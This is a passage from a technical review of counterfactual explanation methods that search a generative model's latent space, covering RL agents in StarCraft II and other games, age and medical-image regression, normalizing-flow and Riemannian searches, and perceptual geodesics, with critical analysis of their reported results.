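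A flatter predictor requires an even longer move. With a gradient of (0.15, 0.05), each step raises the predicted riskiness by only 0.125, so the search takes four steps and covers 3.16 units. With a steeper gradient of (1.2, 0.4), one step moves the code 6.3 units. The linear forecast is then a rise of 8 on a scale only 2 units wide, so the gradient at the starting point gives no useful forecast of the result.

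The prior is only a rough guide to where the real codes lie, because the team gave the term that enforces it a weight of 0.00001. The codes may be more spread out than the prior, which would make a move of 1.58 units shorter than it seems. But the weak penalty may also leave gaps between the codes, and a long step can land in one.

### Recorded neighbours and interpolation

Yeh and colleagues compared the gradient search with two methods that start from recorded frames. The simpler one returns the nearest unlike neighbour, here the training frame with the desired outcome and the smallest observational difference from the query. This difference is the sum of 1 for each changed label, such as "enemy" becoming "empty" in one map cell, and, for each numeric entry, the size of the change divided by the entry's range.

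The other method moves in a straight line from the query's code, *z*₀, toward the neighbour's code, *z*₁:

*z* = (1 − *α*)*z*₀ + *αz*₁.

It increases *α* from 0 and stops once the predicted outcome has shifted far enough. It then makes one plausibility step, trying several lengths and keeping the one that gives the most plausible result. The paper's formula, *α*(*z*₁ − *z*₀) + (1 − *α*)*z*₀, again looks like a misprint, because it gives *z*₁ − *z*₀ when *α* is 1, whereas the team treats *α* = 1 as reaching the neighbour.

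### Cartpole, Canniballs and StarCraft II

The three test games differ mainly in what the agent observes. In *Cartpole*, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four continuous numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *Canniballs*, the agent moves on a grid, gains strength by eating weaker creatures and has to avoid stronger ones. It observes layers of category labels. In a custom scenario in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, the agent fights its way to an enemy command post and can capture smaller targets on the way to get reinforcements. It observes maps with many layers, some numeric and some categorical.

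For each game, the team ran 600 queries, 100 for each outcome variable in each direction. The table gives averages and standard deviations. The anomaly score is the observational difference between a scene and its redrawn version, so a lower score suggests a more plausible scene.

| Game and method | Difference from query | Anomaly score | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cartpole*, neighbour | 1.28 ± 0.71 | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 100% |
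| *Cartpole*, interpolation | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 50% |
| *Cartpole*, gradient | 0.99 ± 0.89 | 0.31 ± 0.54 | 98% |
| *Canniballs*, neighbour | 1,754.91 ± 89.31 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 67% |
| *Canniballs*, interpolation | 5.46 ± 4.10 | 0.20 ± 0.57 | 67% |
| *Canniballs*, gradient | 18.94 ± 20.88 | 12.56 ± 17.13 | 99% |
| *StarCraft II*, neighbour | 1,746.12 ± 573.25 | 7.52 ± 3.88 | 100% |
| *StarCraft II*, interpolation | 1,234.94 ± 880.92 | 30.38 ± 24.87 | 67% |
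| *StarCraft II*, gradient | 83.36 ± 141.25 | 33.73 ± 45.29 | 97% |

The gradient search almost always reached its target. On the two grid games, its counterfactuals were also much closer to the query than any suitable recorded frame, with an average difference about 93 times smaller in *Canniballs* and 21 times smaller in *StarCraft II*. A person comparing two *StarCraft II* maps with 1,746 differences could not tell which ones mattered. In one published example, the goal was a scene with a higher value than the query, and the gradient search added one more target for the agent to capture.

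The results vary widely around these averages, though. In *StarCraft II*, the spread of the differences is larger than their average, so some counterfactuals must have changed several hundred entries while many others changed only a few dozen or fewer. In *Cartpole*, the gain over the neighbours is small compared with the spread. A total difference of 0.99 over four numbers also means each moved by about a quarter of its range on average, which is hardly minimal.

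Interpolation failed for different reasons in different games. It needs a neighbour to move toward, and in *Canniballs* a third of the queries had none. The equal success rates of 67 per cent suggest that interpolation worked there whenever a neighbour existed. In *StarCraft II*, every query had a neighbour, but in a third of cases the predicted outcome didn't shift far enough before the path reached it. (The paper's text gives a success rate of about 67 per cent for all three games, but its table has 50 per cent for *Cartpole*.)

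The gradient search scored worst on plausibility in all three games. Its anomaly scores were 0.31, 12.56 and 33.73, compared with 0.11, 0.00 and 7.52 for the recorded neighbours. Scores for different games aren't comparable, because *Cartpole* has only four numbers and the others have large maps. In *Canniballs*, the autoencoder reproduced real frames perfectly but changed an average of 12.56 labels in the gradient search's scenes, two thirds as many as the search itself had changed.

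### Half-drawn units

A decoder for categorical layers typically scores every label in each cell and outputs the one with the highest score. The scores change smoothly as the latent code changes, but the map changes only when a different label becomes the highest-scoring one in some cell.

Suppose a unit covers two neighbouring cells, and the decoder gives "unit" a score of 0.9 and "empty" a score of 0.1 in both. If the search lowers the score for "unit" to 0.55 in the left cell and 0.45 in the right, the right cell turns empty and half a unit remains. Moving a command post can also go wrong. If its score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 at the old place and risen from 0.1 to 0.6 at the new one, the map shows two command posts, although the game always has only one.

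In a grey-scale image, the same intermediate codes might give two faint copies of the object. On a categorical map, each copy is either fully there or missing, so a small error in the scores can produce a whole object. Mixed layers can also contradict each other, for example when one gives a unit's health in a cell where the layer of unit types is empty. *Cartpole* avoids these problems because a small change to an angle gives another valid angle.

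Yeh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the faults they found. In scenes decoded from codes between those of two real *StarCraft II* scenes, the typical mistakes were partly drawn units and duplicates of unique structures.

### How much the plausibility step and joint training help

The team used those in-between scenes to find out how high an anomaly score has to be before a scene is visibly wrong. They labelled 4,176 of them as normal or anomalous and tuned a threshold on about half. On the rest, the threshold agreed with the labels 95 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for calling every scene normal.

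They then reran the *StarCraft II* queries, once without the plausibility step and once with an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct scenes. After training this autoencoder, they trained outcome predictors on its codes, and these were about as accurate as the original predictors. The table gives the number of flagged scenes (those above the threshold).

| Training and method | Plausibility step | Difference from query | Flagged scenes | Valid |
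|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, interpolation | no | 1,224.06 | 20 | 69% |
| Joint, interpolation | yes | 1,234.94 | 4 | 67% |
| Joint, gradient | no | 82.44 | 48 | 97% |
| Joint, gradient | yes | 83.36 | 46 | 97% |
| Redrawing only, interpolation | no | 887.66 | 150 | 59% |
| Redrawing only, interpolation | yes | 881.94 | 69 | 44% |
| Redrawing only, gradient | no | 123.34 | 107 | 81% |
| Redrawing only, gradient | yes | 124.17 | 107 | 81% |

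Joint training clearly mattered more for the gradient search. Without it, the number of flagged scenes rose from 46 to 107, and fewer searches succeeded. (The search with neither addition is equivalent to the xGEMs method of 2018.) Joint training probably helps because a code trained only for redrawing can scatter information about an outcome across the latent space. A predictor can still learn to use that information, but its gradient may not point toward realistic scenes.

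The plausibility step barely improved the gradient search. Flagged scenes fell from 48 to 46 in 600 queries, a change too small to be meaningful when the threshold itself is wrong for about one scene in twenty. For interpolation, they fell from 20 to 4, but part of this larger drop follows from the method. Interpolation tries several step lengths and keeps the one with the lowest anomaly score, and the same score then determines whether the scene is flagged.

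The gradient search instead follows each outcome step with a plausibility step of fixed scale. The outcome step's multiplier is five times as large, so the next outcome step can undo the improvement in plausibility. Testing several lengths for the gradient search's last plausibility step would show whether this is the cause, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

Improving plausibility can also reduce validity. With the autoencoder trained only for redrawing, the plausibility step more than halved the number of flagged scenes from interpolation but lowered interpolation's success rate from 59 to 44 per cent. Interpolation applies this step after the outcome has reached its target, so it can push the outcome back below the target.

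### A plausibility check from the same autoencoder

The anomaly score depends on the same encoder and decoder that produced the counterfactual, so it tests whether the two are consistent with each other, which isn't quite the same as whether the scene looks real. If the encoder exactly inverted the decoder, every scene would score zero, however unrealistic. With a normalizing flow, which is exactly invertible, even television static would score zero.

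The *Cartpole* results show signs of this problem. The interpolated counterfactuals had an average anomaly score of 0.07, lower than the 0.11 for recorded frames. The counterfactuals can't be more realistic than recorded frames, so at least some of the difference must come from how easily the autoencoder reproduces its own output.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) showed the same weakness in anomaly detection, where an autoencoder can perfectly reproduce inputs far from all its training data. In the simplest case, a linear autoencoder trained on points between (0, 0) and (1, 1) along a diagonal line learns to copy anything on that line, including (100, 100). The paper's experiments on tables and images connect this failure to nonlinear autoencoders.

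*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) traces the problem to the training loss, which lowers the reconstruction error on the training data but does nothing to keep it high on other inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to agents, warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

Yeh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that they only needed to make scenes more likely during the search, not to estimate exact probabilities. They had also tried a different kind of outlier detector, but it did poorly on labelled *StarCraft II* scenes. The score's 95 per cent agreement with the labels is evidence that it detects broken units, but all the labelled scenes came from interpolation between real ones. A gradient search can find scenes outside that region, and nobody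 has tested the threshold on those.

### Validity without the agent

The success rates of 97 to 99 per cent have a similar weakness. The search counts a counterfactual as valid when the predictor gives the wanted outcome for its code. The team didn't pass the decoded scene back to the agent to check whether its value estimate, confidence or riskiness had changed. Using a trained surrogate this way is common practice, as they point out, and someone with only recordings has no other option. But they had trained these agents themselves, so they could have run the check.

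The predictors' errors could be large enough to matter. The team reports a mean squared error below 0.1 on held-out frames, for outcomes between −1 and 1. An error just under that limit would mean a typical miss of about 0.3, more than half the required shift of 0.5. The search also follows the predictor's gradient, so it is more likely to find adversarial examples, codes where the predictor is wrong in the wanted direction.

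Joint training could make this worse. The predictors take the code as input directly, so the code can contain information the decoder doesn't use about an outcome. Suppose one latent number closely tracks riskiness but has no effect on the decoded scene. The search could reach the target by changing that number alone, and the decoded scene would be identical to the query. The higher success rate after joint training, 97 per cent instead of 81, might therefore overstate how many scenes would change the agent's estimates.

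The average differences show that the scenes usually did change, so this can't be the full explanation. But the interpolation results for *Canniballs* look suspicious. The full path to the neighbour changes about 1,755 labels, yet the predicted outcome reached its target after only about 5 had changed. Those five may have been the ones that mattered, for example by placing a stronger creature next to the agent. Or the latent code may have moved a long way before many new labels outscored the old ones, and the predictor may have responded to the code rather than to anything on the map.

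Running the agent on the decoded scene would distinguish these cases. Huber and colleagues found low flip rates for Olson's method, which shows how far a real agent's response can differ from what generated frames suggest. An easier check, which needs only the surrogate, would be to encode the decoded scene again and see whether the predicted outcome stays the same.

The 2022 paper also has no study with people. Yeh and colleagues list this as future work, along with better safeguards against changes too small for a person to notice.

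### Predicting an age from a photograph

Networks that predict a number from an image pose the same problem without an agent. Ha and Bender explained a network that estimates people's ages, using two searches based on diffusion models. One changes pixels and uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the changes. The other changes the latent code of a diffusion autoencoder, which splits a photograph into a semantic code for its general content and a noise map for fine detail. This second search keeps the noise map fixed and minimises

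(*r*(*G*(*z*)) − *ỹ*)² + *λ*‖*z* − *z*₀‖₁,

where *r* is the age network, *ỹ* the wanted age and *z* the semantic code. Unlike the search for agents, it runs the real network on the decoded image at every step, so its stopping rule tests the model under study. It also has a distance term, with *λ* at 0.00001. Without that term, the changes were drastic and sometimes made no sense. When the distance was between pixels instead of codes, the image and the predicted age hardly changed.

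Step size mattered here too. The team used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each latent number, and settled on a learning rate of 0.002. Higher rates risked moving the latent point off the data manifold and produced poor images.

Faces labelled young had a target age of 80, and those labelled old had a target of 10. To test whether the changes were specific to the first network, Ha and Bender trained a second age network and compared the two predictions for each counterfactual. On ages scaled from 0 to 1, the predictions differed by an average of 0.260 for the pixel search and 0.184 for the latent search, so the latent search seems to depend less on quirks of the first network. But 0.184 is more than three times the search's 0.05 tolerance for reaching its target, and it's hard to know how much of that difference the search caused without the networks' average disagreement on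 ordinary photographs.

The latent search also changed the person more than the pixel search did, altering an average of 3.61 out of 40 facial attributes, against 2.68. A face-recognition network matched the edited photograph with the original in 80.1 per cent of cases, against 93.1 per cent for the pixel search. Some of this change is unavoidable when a face has to age by decades.

In a simpler test, the network had to predict how red a square was in small images with a grey background. The latent search was slightly less accurate on colour, changed the background nearly three times as much, and in one published case moved the square.

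For one person with a predicted age of 20, raising the prediction to 40 mainly added an earring. At 60, the jaw and neck had changed shape, the hair had thinned and wrinkles had appeared. At 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner too.

The latent search also often added glasses to make young people look older. Ha and Bender tested this by using a separate image editor to put glasses on people in real photographs. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is stronger evidence than the counterfactuals alone, because it doesn't depend on the search or its decoder. But the editor repainted the whole area around the eyes, so repainting it without adding glasses would have been a useful control.

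### Grading a scan in one step

The search needs no iteration if the predictor is linear in the latent code. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on semantic codes of 512 numbers to separate, for example, fractured from intact vertebrae. They measured severity by a code's distance from the classifier's boundary, and fitted a straight line to convert this distance into a clinical grade.

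To find a counterfactual with a chosen grade, the method reverses that conversion and moves the code straight toward or away from the boundary, so it has no local minima to get stuck in and no step size to tune. Suppose the classifier's score for a code (*a*, *b*) is 3*a* + 4*b* − 5. At (1, 0) the score is −2, and dividing by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives a distance of −0.4. If the grade is 1 plus twice the distance, this scan has a grade of 0.2. A grade of 2 needs a distance of 0.5, so the code has to move 0.9 units in the direction (0.6, 0.8), to (1.54, 0.72).

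As with Clarity, the counterfactuals explain only a classifier trained on codes. The severity scale also relies on the assumption that a code's distance from the classifier's boundary reflects how severe the fracture is. The classifier is trained only to detect whether a fracture is present, so a code may lie far from the boundary because the fracture is easy to recognise, even if it isn't severe.

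When Atad and colleagues encoded vertebrae with a GAN-based model, the reconstructed images looked similar overall but had mostly lost the cavity that marks the fracture. The diffusion autoencoder kept more of the cavity.

### Agents with continuous actions

An agent controlling an insulin pump or a rocket engine outputs a dose or a thrust, which can take any value in a range. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, by Dong, Zhang and Feng, covers such agents, but it changes their actions and lets the observations follow from them. For a patient with diabetes, the method looks for a sequence of doses over the past hour that would have controlled blood glucose better while staying close to the doses the patient received.

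The method measures the distance between two sequences by adding up |*a* − *a′*| / (|*a*| + *δ*) over all the steps, where *a* is the original dose, *a′* the new one and *δ* a small constant. Each change is therefore measured relative to the original dose. With *δ* at 0.01, raising a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 units adds 0.75 to the distance, while giving 0.03 units where the patient had received none adds 3. This discourages adding a dose where there was none more than increasing an existing one. In the paper's example, the original hour had a total reward of 12.8, and the best alternative had 13.7 at a distance of 1.13.

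Dong and his co-authors use gradients to train the weights of a new policy, not to search over an input or a latent code. They train it with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which gives the policy the usual reward for good glucose control and penalizes it at the end of each hour for how far its doses are from the original ones. After training, the policy produces alternatives for many recorded hours without a new search for each one.

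On a simulated lunar lander, the trained policy found at least one better sequence for 81 per cent of recorded flights. Running the original kind of policy again found one for 61 per cent. When the lander had to switch off its engines in certain states, the figure fell to 31 per cent. Each test set had only 12 flights, though the team repeated the experiment seven times.

These counterfactuals show how a different course of action would have turned out, but not why the agent chose the original one. Explaining a dose would require finding the glucose reading at which the agent would have injected, say, half a unit more. The search for outcome variables could be adapted to do this by treating the dose as another number to shift. It wouldn't need a latent space for this agent, which observes only the glucose level, its rate of change and the patient's carbohydrate intake.

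## The geometry of latent steps, 2019–2026

A latent search adjusts a code, but the person reading the explanation sees a decoded image. To compare it with a pixel search, one has to know how the image moves. At each step, the code moves by the step size *η* times the latent gradient, *J*ᵀ∇*x* *f*(*x*), where *J* is the decoder Jacobian. The decoder turns this small change of code into a change of pixels, which means multiplying by *J* once more. So the image moves by about

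*η* *J* *J*ᵀ ∇*x* *f*(*x*),

while a pixel search moves it by *η* ∇*x* *f*(*x*). For a small step, the matrix *J* *J*ᵀ is the whole difference between the two searches.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and real images vary a lot in the first but hardly at all in the second. A decoder that has learned this might have the Jacobian *J* = diag(1, 0.01), so raising the first latent number by 1 raises the first pixel by 1, while raising the second by 1 raises the second pixel by only 0.01. If the classifier's gradient is (1, 10), a pixel search steps in that direction, mostly away from the data. In a latent search, *J*ᵀ turns the gradient into the latent step (1, 0.1), and *J* turns that step into the pixel change (1, 0.001). The two multiplications shrink the second pixel's component by a factor of 10,000.

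To raise the output by 1, the pixel search changes the image by about (0.01, 0.1) and the latent search by about (0.99, 0.001). The latent counterfactual is ten times as large, but it differs from the query in a way that real images differ from each other. A classifier can easily have a gradient like this one, because training only on real data does little to limit its response to changes that never occur in that data.

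### Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals

*Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021) used this effect to explain why a latent search can give readable results. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further. The decoder is a normalizing flow, which is a diffeomorphism because it is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

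The search encodes the query by running the flow backwards, then follows the latent gradient of the target class's probability until that probability passes 0.99. It has no distance term. Goldwasser and Hooker still used this plain latent step in 2025, in a method that applies to any generative model with a short latent code.

A flow gives every possible image exactly one code, so it loses no information. Even an image with adversarial noise added has a code, but that code is far from the original image's. In the two-pixel example, moving the second pixel by 0.1 takes 10 latent units. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA, where adversarial examples were close to their queries in pixel space but far from them in latent space.

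They also proved that the search stays near the data under certain conditions. The data must lie in a layer of small thickness *δ* around a surface with fewer dimensions than the image, and the flow must fit the data well. Then, as *δ* shrinks to zero, so do the parts of *J* *J*ᵀ that would move the image out of the layer. The argument has three steps:

1. A good fit means that the flow puts nearly all its probability inside the layer. (If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, is below *ε*, the share is more than 1 − *ε*.)
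2. The flow gets this probability from a bell-shaped distribution of codes, whose width is fixed and doesn't depend on *δ*.
3. To fit that distribution into a thinner layer, the decoder has to compress it more strongly, so its derivatives out of the layer become smaller.

A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, under the stronger assumption that the decoder can produce every point on the data surface. The decoders that left out the ball in *Pong* or the bullets in *Space Invaders* don't meet this condition.

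Both theorems describe a limit, but a real dataset has a fixed, unknown thickness. In the two-pixel example, a classifier with a slope of 10,000 in the second pixel would still move that pixel as much as the first. The calculation also holds only for small steps, and a step that stays near the surface can still leave the data, because the surface can have holes.

### Tests on a helix, faces and crowds

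The clearest test used points along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space, with the upper and lower halves as the two classes. Dombrowski's team ran 1,000 successful searches in the input space and 1,000 in the latent space, then measured how far the results were from the curve. The median distance was 2.34 for the input-space searches and 0.01 for the latent-space searches. On image datasets, the flows' Jacobians had a few large singular values and many small ones, as the theory predicts for data near a thin surface.

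On images, the latent search closed the top of a handwritten 4 to make a 9, turned hair blond, and brightened the middle of chest X-rays so that the heart looked larger. The team also used it to explain a network that counts pedestrians in video frames from a shopping mall. The search raised the count by drawing new people at the edges of the frame or around dark areas, and lowered it by replacing people with floor, including the lines between the tiles.

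The pixel search also changed the network's count, but its frames showed the same people as before. The network marked heads where there was nobody and missed people in plain view. A second counting network did not make these errors on the same frames. The two networks' outputs largely agreed on the frames from the latent search. Results were similar on the other datasets, where the second model was a simple classifier.

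Agreement with a second model shows that a counterfactual doesn't depend on one network's quirks, but a developer may be looking for those quirks. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, deleting the tag should change its answer but not that of a sound second model. The agreement test would count this outcome as a failure, whereas the evaluation of DiVE counted it as a success. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that the images contain real features of the target class, but weak evidence that the classifier uses them.

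Flows also need a lot of memory because every layer has to be as large as the image. For faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the team switched to a pretrained GAN and had to estimate each photograph's latent code. They also shrank the images to 64 by 64 before classifying them, so each pixel the classifier received corresponded to 256 pixels in the counterfactual. Most of the fine detail in the counterfactuals therefore can't have affected the classifier's decision.

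### Realistic images that still fool a classifier

The decoder suppresses a change only if real data rarely contain it. Suppose both pixels in the example vary freely, so the Jacobian is diag(1, 1). The latent step is then (1, 10), the same as the pixel step. If the first number is the shape of a cat's ears and the second is a slight sheen on its fur, the search will mostly change the sheen and may produce a flawless picture of a cat that the classifier labels a dog.

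Such a picture is an on-manifold adversarial example. Zaher and colleagues cite several teams that found or produced them, including Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 and Stutz and colleagues in 2019, and argue that a powerful generator makes the problem worse. Such a generator can produce more subtle variations of a realistic image, and the search can use any of them to change the output.

Like the haze, such a picture may accurately show what the classifier responds to but be useless to a person who can't see the change.

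### Measuring a latent step by what it changes

Equal latent distances can also produce very unequal changes in the image, by a factor of 100 with the Jacobian diag(1, 0.01).

Even the direction of the search depends on how the latent space is scaled. Suppose two decoders can draw exactly the same images, but the first has the Jacobian diag(1, 1) and the second diag(1, 3). For a classifier with the gradient (1, 1), a latent gradient step moves the image in the direction (1, 1) with the first decoder and (1, 9) with the second, so the two decoders give different explanations of the same classifier.

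The remedy is to measure each latent step by how much it changes the decoded image. A world map needs a similar correction, because a degree of longitude covers about 111 kilometres at the equator but only half that at 60 degrees north. A rule that gives the length of a small step at every point is called a Riemannian metric. When it takes its lengths from the image space through the decoder, it is a pullback metric. In symbols, a small latent step *v* has the squared length

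*v*ᵀ *M* *v*, with *M* = *J*ᵀ *G* *J*,

where the matrix *G* says how to measure small changes to the image. If *G* is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary straight-line distance between pixels. For diag(1, 0.01), *M* is diag(1, 0.0001), so a unit step in the second latent number has a length of √0.0001, or 0.01, as it should. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the path's length, and the shortest path between two points is a geodesic.

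### Riemannian descent

Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, used a pullback metric to correct the direction of each step. Their search moves the code by

*z* ← *z* − *η* *r*/‖*r*‖, with *r* = *M*⁻¹ ∇*z* ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss for the wanted class. Dividing by the length of *r* makes every latent step equally long. Multiplying by the inverse of *M* removes the effect of scaling. The second decoder's latent gradient is (1, 3) and its *M* is diag(1, 9), so *r* is proportional to (1, 1/3), and the decoder turns that into (1, 1). The two decoders now agree.

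However, this correction also removes the protection that Dombrowski and colleagues relied on. For diag(1, 0.01) and the gradient (1, 10), the latent gradient is (1, 0.1). Multiplying it by the inverse of *M* gives (1, 1,000), which decodes to (1, 10), the original pixel step. The correction restores the pixel step whenever the code is as long as the image, as in a flow. With a shorter code, it keeps every part of the pixel gradient that the decoder can produce.

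Pegios's team therefore added a second ingredient. Their variational autoencoder gives both an average image, *μ*(*z*), and an uncertainty, *σ*(*z*), for each code. They built the uncertainty to stay near zero close to the training codes and to grow elsewhere. The metric becomes

*M* = *J*μᵀ *J*μ + *J*σᵀ *J*σ,

with one Jacobian for the average and one for the uncertainty. A step toward unfamiliar codes raises the uncertainty quickly, so it counts as long, and the search mostly avoids it. If the uncertainty adds 1 to the second entry of *M* in the example, the image again moves by about (1, 0.001).

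They tried this on a gently curved sheet of points with a hole in the middle. A plain latent search on the autoencoder left the data. Searches through a normalizing flow crossed the hole, while the Riemannian searches went around it. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, which is about searches leaving a thin layer, not crossing a gap within it.

On census records, the task was to change a prediction of whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After 50 steps, the plain latent search had changed 99 per cent of the predictions, compared with about 70 per cent for the Riemannian searches. After 150 steps, the Riemannian searches reached 97 per cent, and their average Manhattan distance from the query was about 1.8, compared with 3.65 for the plain search. Some of that gap arose because the plain search kept moving after it had changed the prediction. But its average distance was already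 2.97 after 50 steps, so the Riemannian searches found closer counterfactuals, though they needed more steps.

One of these searches also builds the classifier into the metric. It measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, instead of how much it changes the input. Pegios and colleagues expected this to smooth the search near the decision boundary.

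All the real data in these tests was tabular. Zaher and colleagues object that neither version of the metric suits images. Under pixel distance, adding a faint haze can be a smaller change than moving an object. An ordinary classifier's features have their own adversarial weaknesses, so two images can look the same to a person but be far apart in those features, or look different but be close together. A latent distance built from either measure has that measure's faults, however carefully the geometry accounts for the decoder.

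### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Their own method, published in 2026, measures distance with a separate robust network trained on ImageNet photographs. It compares two images by their activations at five layers of this network. It squares the differences, divides each layer's total by the number of activations in the layer so that large layers don't dominate, and adds up the results. An image change that barely changes these activations therefore adds almost nothing to the distance.

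The method also replaces the single moving point with a path of latent codes. The path runs from the code of the query, such as a cat, to the code of a photograph from the target class, such as a dog. By default, it has eleven points, *z*₀ to *z*₁₀, which start out evenly spaced on a straight line.

In the first phase, both ends stay fixed, and 200 gradient steps adjust the points between them to minimise the path's energy,

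*E* = (*T*/2) Σᵢ Σₖ ‖*h*ₖ(*G*(*z*ᵢ₊₁)) − *h*ₖ(*G*(*z*ᵢ))‖² / *N*ₖ.

Here *T* is the number of intervals, *G*(*z*) is the decoded image, *h*ₖ gives the activations of layer *k* of the robust network, and *N*ₖ is the number of those activations. Squaring favours equal steps. For example, covering a distance of 4 in two steps of 2 gives a sum of squares of 8, while steps of 1 and 3 give 10. The resulting path approximates a geodesic, along which the image changes gradually from cat to dog.

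The second phase releases the dog's end of the path and runs for 300 steps, minimising

*E* + *λ* ℓ(*f*(*G*(*z*₁₀)), *y′*).

Without the loss term, the endpoint would return to the query, because a path whose points all coincide has zero energy. The weight *λ* starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps, so the search first shortens the path and then holds its end in the target class. With *λ* fixed at 0.0001, only 37 per cent of the endpoints kept the target label, against 95 per cent when it grew.

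Every 50 steps, the method also re-anchors the path. Of the points on the path that the classifier already labels "dog", the one nearest the query becomes the new endpoint. If the label changes to "dog" at the seventh of the eleven points, the method drops the last four and inserts new points between the remaining seven. Repeating this moves the endpoint, still labeled "dog", closer to the cat.

The choice of target photograph had little effect on the counterfactual. For each cat, the team ran the search with 15 different dogs as targets. The counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random pairs of dogs, measured by a standard perceptual distance.

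### Results on animal faces

The main comparison used a StyleGAN2 generator and ordinary classifiers on AFHQ, a collection of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. Every method used the same generator and encoder and ran for the same number of steps.

| Method | Flip rate | Semantic margin | Ordinary FID | Robust FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | −0.48 | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| Plain latent gradient | 92% | −0.14 | 23.5 | 46.7 |
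| Riemannian, pixel metric | 96% | 0.03 | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| Riemannian, classifier features | 94% | 0.05 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics | 95% | 0.74 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

The semantic margin measures whether a counterfactual meant to show a dog is near real dogs. It measures distance using the features of another robust network that the search did not use. For each counterfactual, the team found the 16 nearest training images of the target class and the 16 nearest of any other class. The margin is the average distance to the second set minus the average distance to the first. If the nearest dogs are 4.3 units away on average and the nearest other animals are 5.0, the margin is 0.7. A negative margin means the counterfactual is still closer to other animals.

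The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, here the counterfactuals and real photographs of the target class. It measures how much the average and spread of their network features differ, so a lower score means the sets are more alike. Robust FID is the same calculation with features from a robust network.

The flip rates hardly differ, and REVISE has the highest, but its margin of −0.48 suggests that most of its "dogs" still look like the original animals. REVISE's FID is about twice that of the geodesic method with ordinary features and more than five times as high with robust ones, so ordinary FID misses much of the difference between the methods. The rise in REVISE's own FID from 18.5 with ordinary features to 50.1 with robust ones isn't meaningful by itself, because the two scores come from different networks and needn't share a scale.

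The ranking also depends on the choice of distance. REVISE's counterfactuals were closer to the query than the geodesic method's by straight-line pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14), but much farther away by a robust distance (2.70 against 0.31).

### How far the results can be trusted

Most of the improvement may come from robust features in general rather than from geodesics. In a separate test, the team ran the plain latent search on a robust classifier and got a robust FID of 16.6, compared with 39.7 on an ordinary classifier and 9.4 for the geodesic method. The comparison is imperfect because the search on the robust classifier explains a different model.

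The method and the measures on which it scores well both use robust features. Zaher and colleagues used different networks for the two, which prevents the search from exploiting errors specific to one network. But adversarial training may bias both networks in similar ways, so a search that minimises change in one robust network's features will probably also score well when measured with another's.

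The new method also has the advantage of a target photograph of a dog, whereas the other searches start from the cat and never receive one. An unchanged photograph of a dog would have a flip rate near 100 per cent and an excellent semantic margin, but would explain almost nothing about the cat. The geodesic method does better than that, since its counterfactuals were also the closest to their queries by the perceptual measures. Starting the older searches from the same photographs would show how much of the margin comes from the starting point, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

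The Riemannian searches in the table also differ from the originals. Zaher's team state that the original code isn't public, although the 2024 paper links to a public repository. They wrote their own version for GANs, using a metric without the uncertainty term that penalized moving away from the data. Without that term, the pixel-metric version is the pixel gradient minus whatever the generator can't produce, so its weak results on images don't show how the full method would perform.

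The method's own semantic margin is also reported inconsistently. It is 0.74 in the main results but 0.42 in a later table comparing robust networks, for what is described as the default setting. Even the lower figure is far above the best rival's 0.05.

Nobody asked people to judge the pictures, so the claim that the changes are meaningful to people rests on the published examples and on networks used as a substitute for human perception. The examples look convincing, with changes to the ears, muzzle and fur while the pose and background stay the same. A small study in which people named the animal and described the change would test the claim more directly.

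It is also unclear how much the counterfactuals reveal about the classifier. Its gradient acts only on the end of the path, while the generator and the robust network shape the rest. When the team explained two classifiers of different designs, both sets of counterfactuals changed the features that distinguish the species. The two classifiers may use the same features, or the method may produce a typical dog regardless of the classifier. If a classifier relied on a faint texture that the robust network ignores, the method might change the muzzle instead and hide the weakness. Testing a classifier with a planted shortcut could have distinguished these cases, but none of the experiments included one.

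The computing demands are moderate for a laboratory. Training each StyleGAN2 generator on the animal or plant photographs took about 140 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, and real photographs also need an encoder. After that, one counterfactual of 512 by 512 pixels takes 3.4 minutes, compared with 1.6 for the plain latent gradient and 5.7 for the Riemannian searches, which must solve a system of equations at every step. The robust network is a larger obstacle. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that its distances are most reliable for images like those it was trained on, so a hospital might need to train one on its own scans.

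### Adding a probability density

The geodesic method encourages realism through the path. *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) presents PLACE, which instead estimates how probable the final code is. PLACE combines an ordinary autoencoder with a normalizing flow over the autoencoder's codes. The flow can calculate the density of any code within the target class, and it needs less memory than a flow over pixels.

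The search minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- a decision loss that falls to zero once the target probability passes 0.55;
- the straight-line distance between the old and new codes;
- the negative logarithm of the new code's density in the target class;
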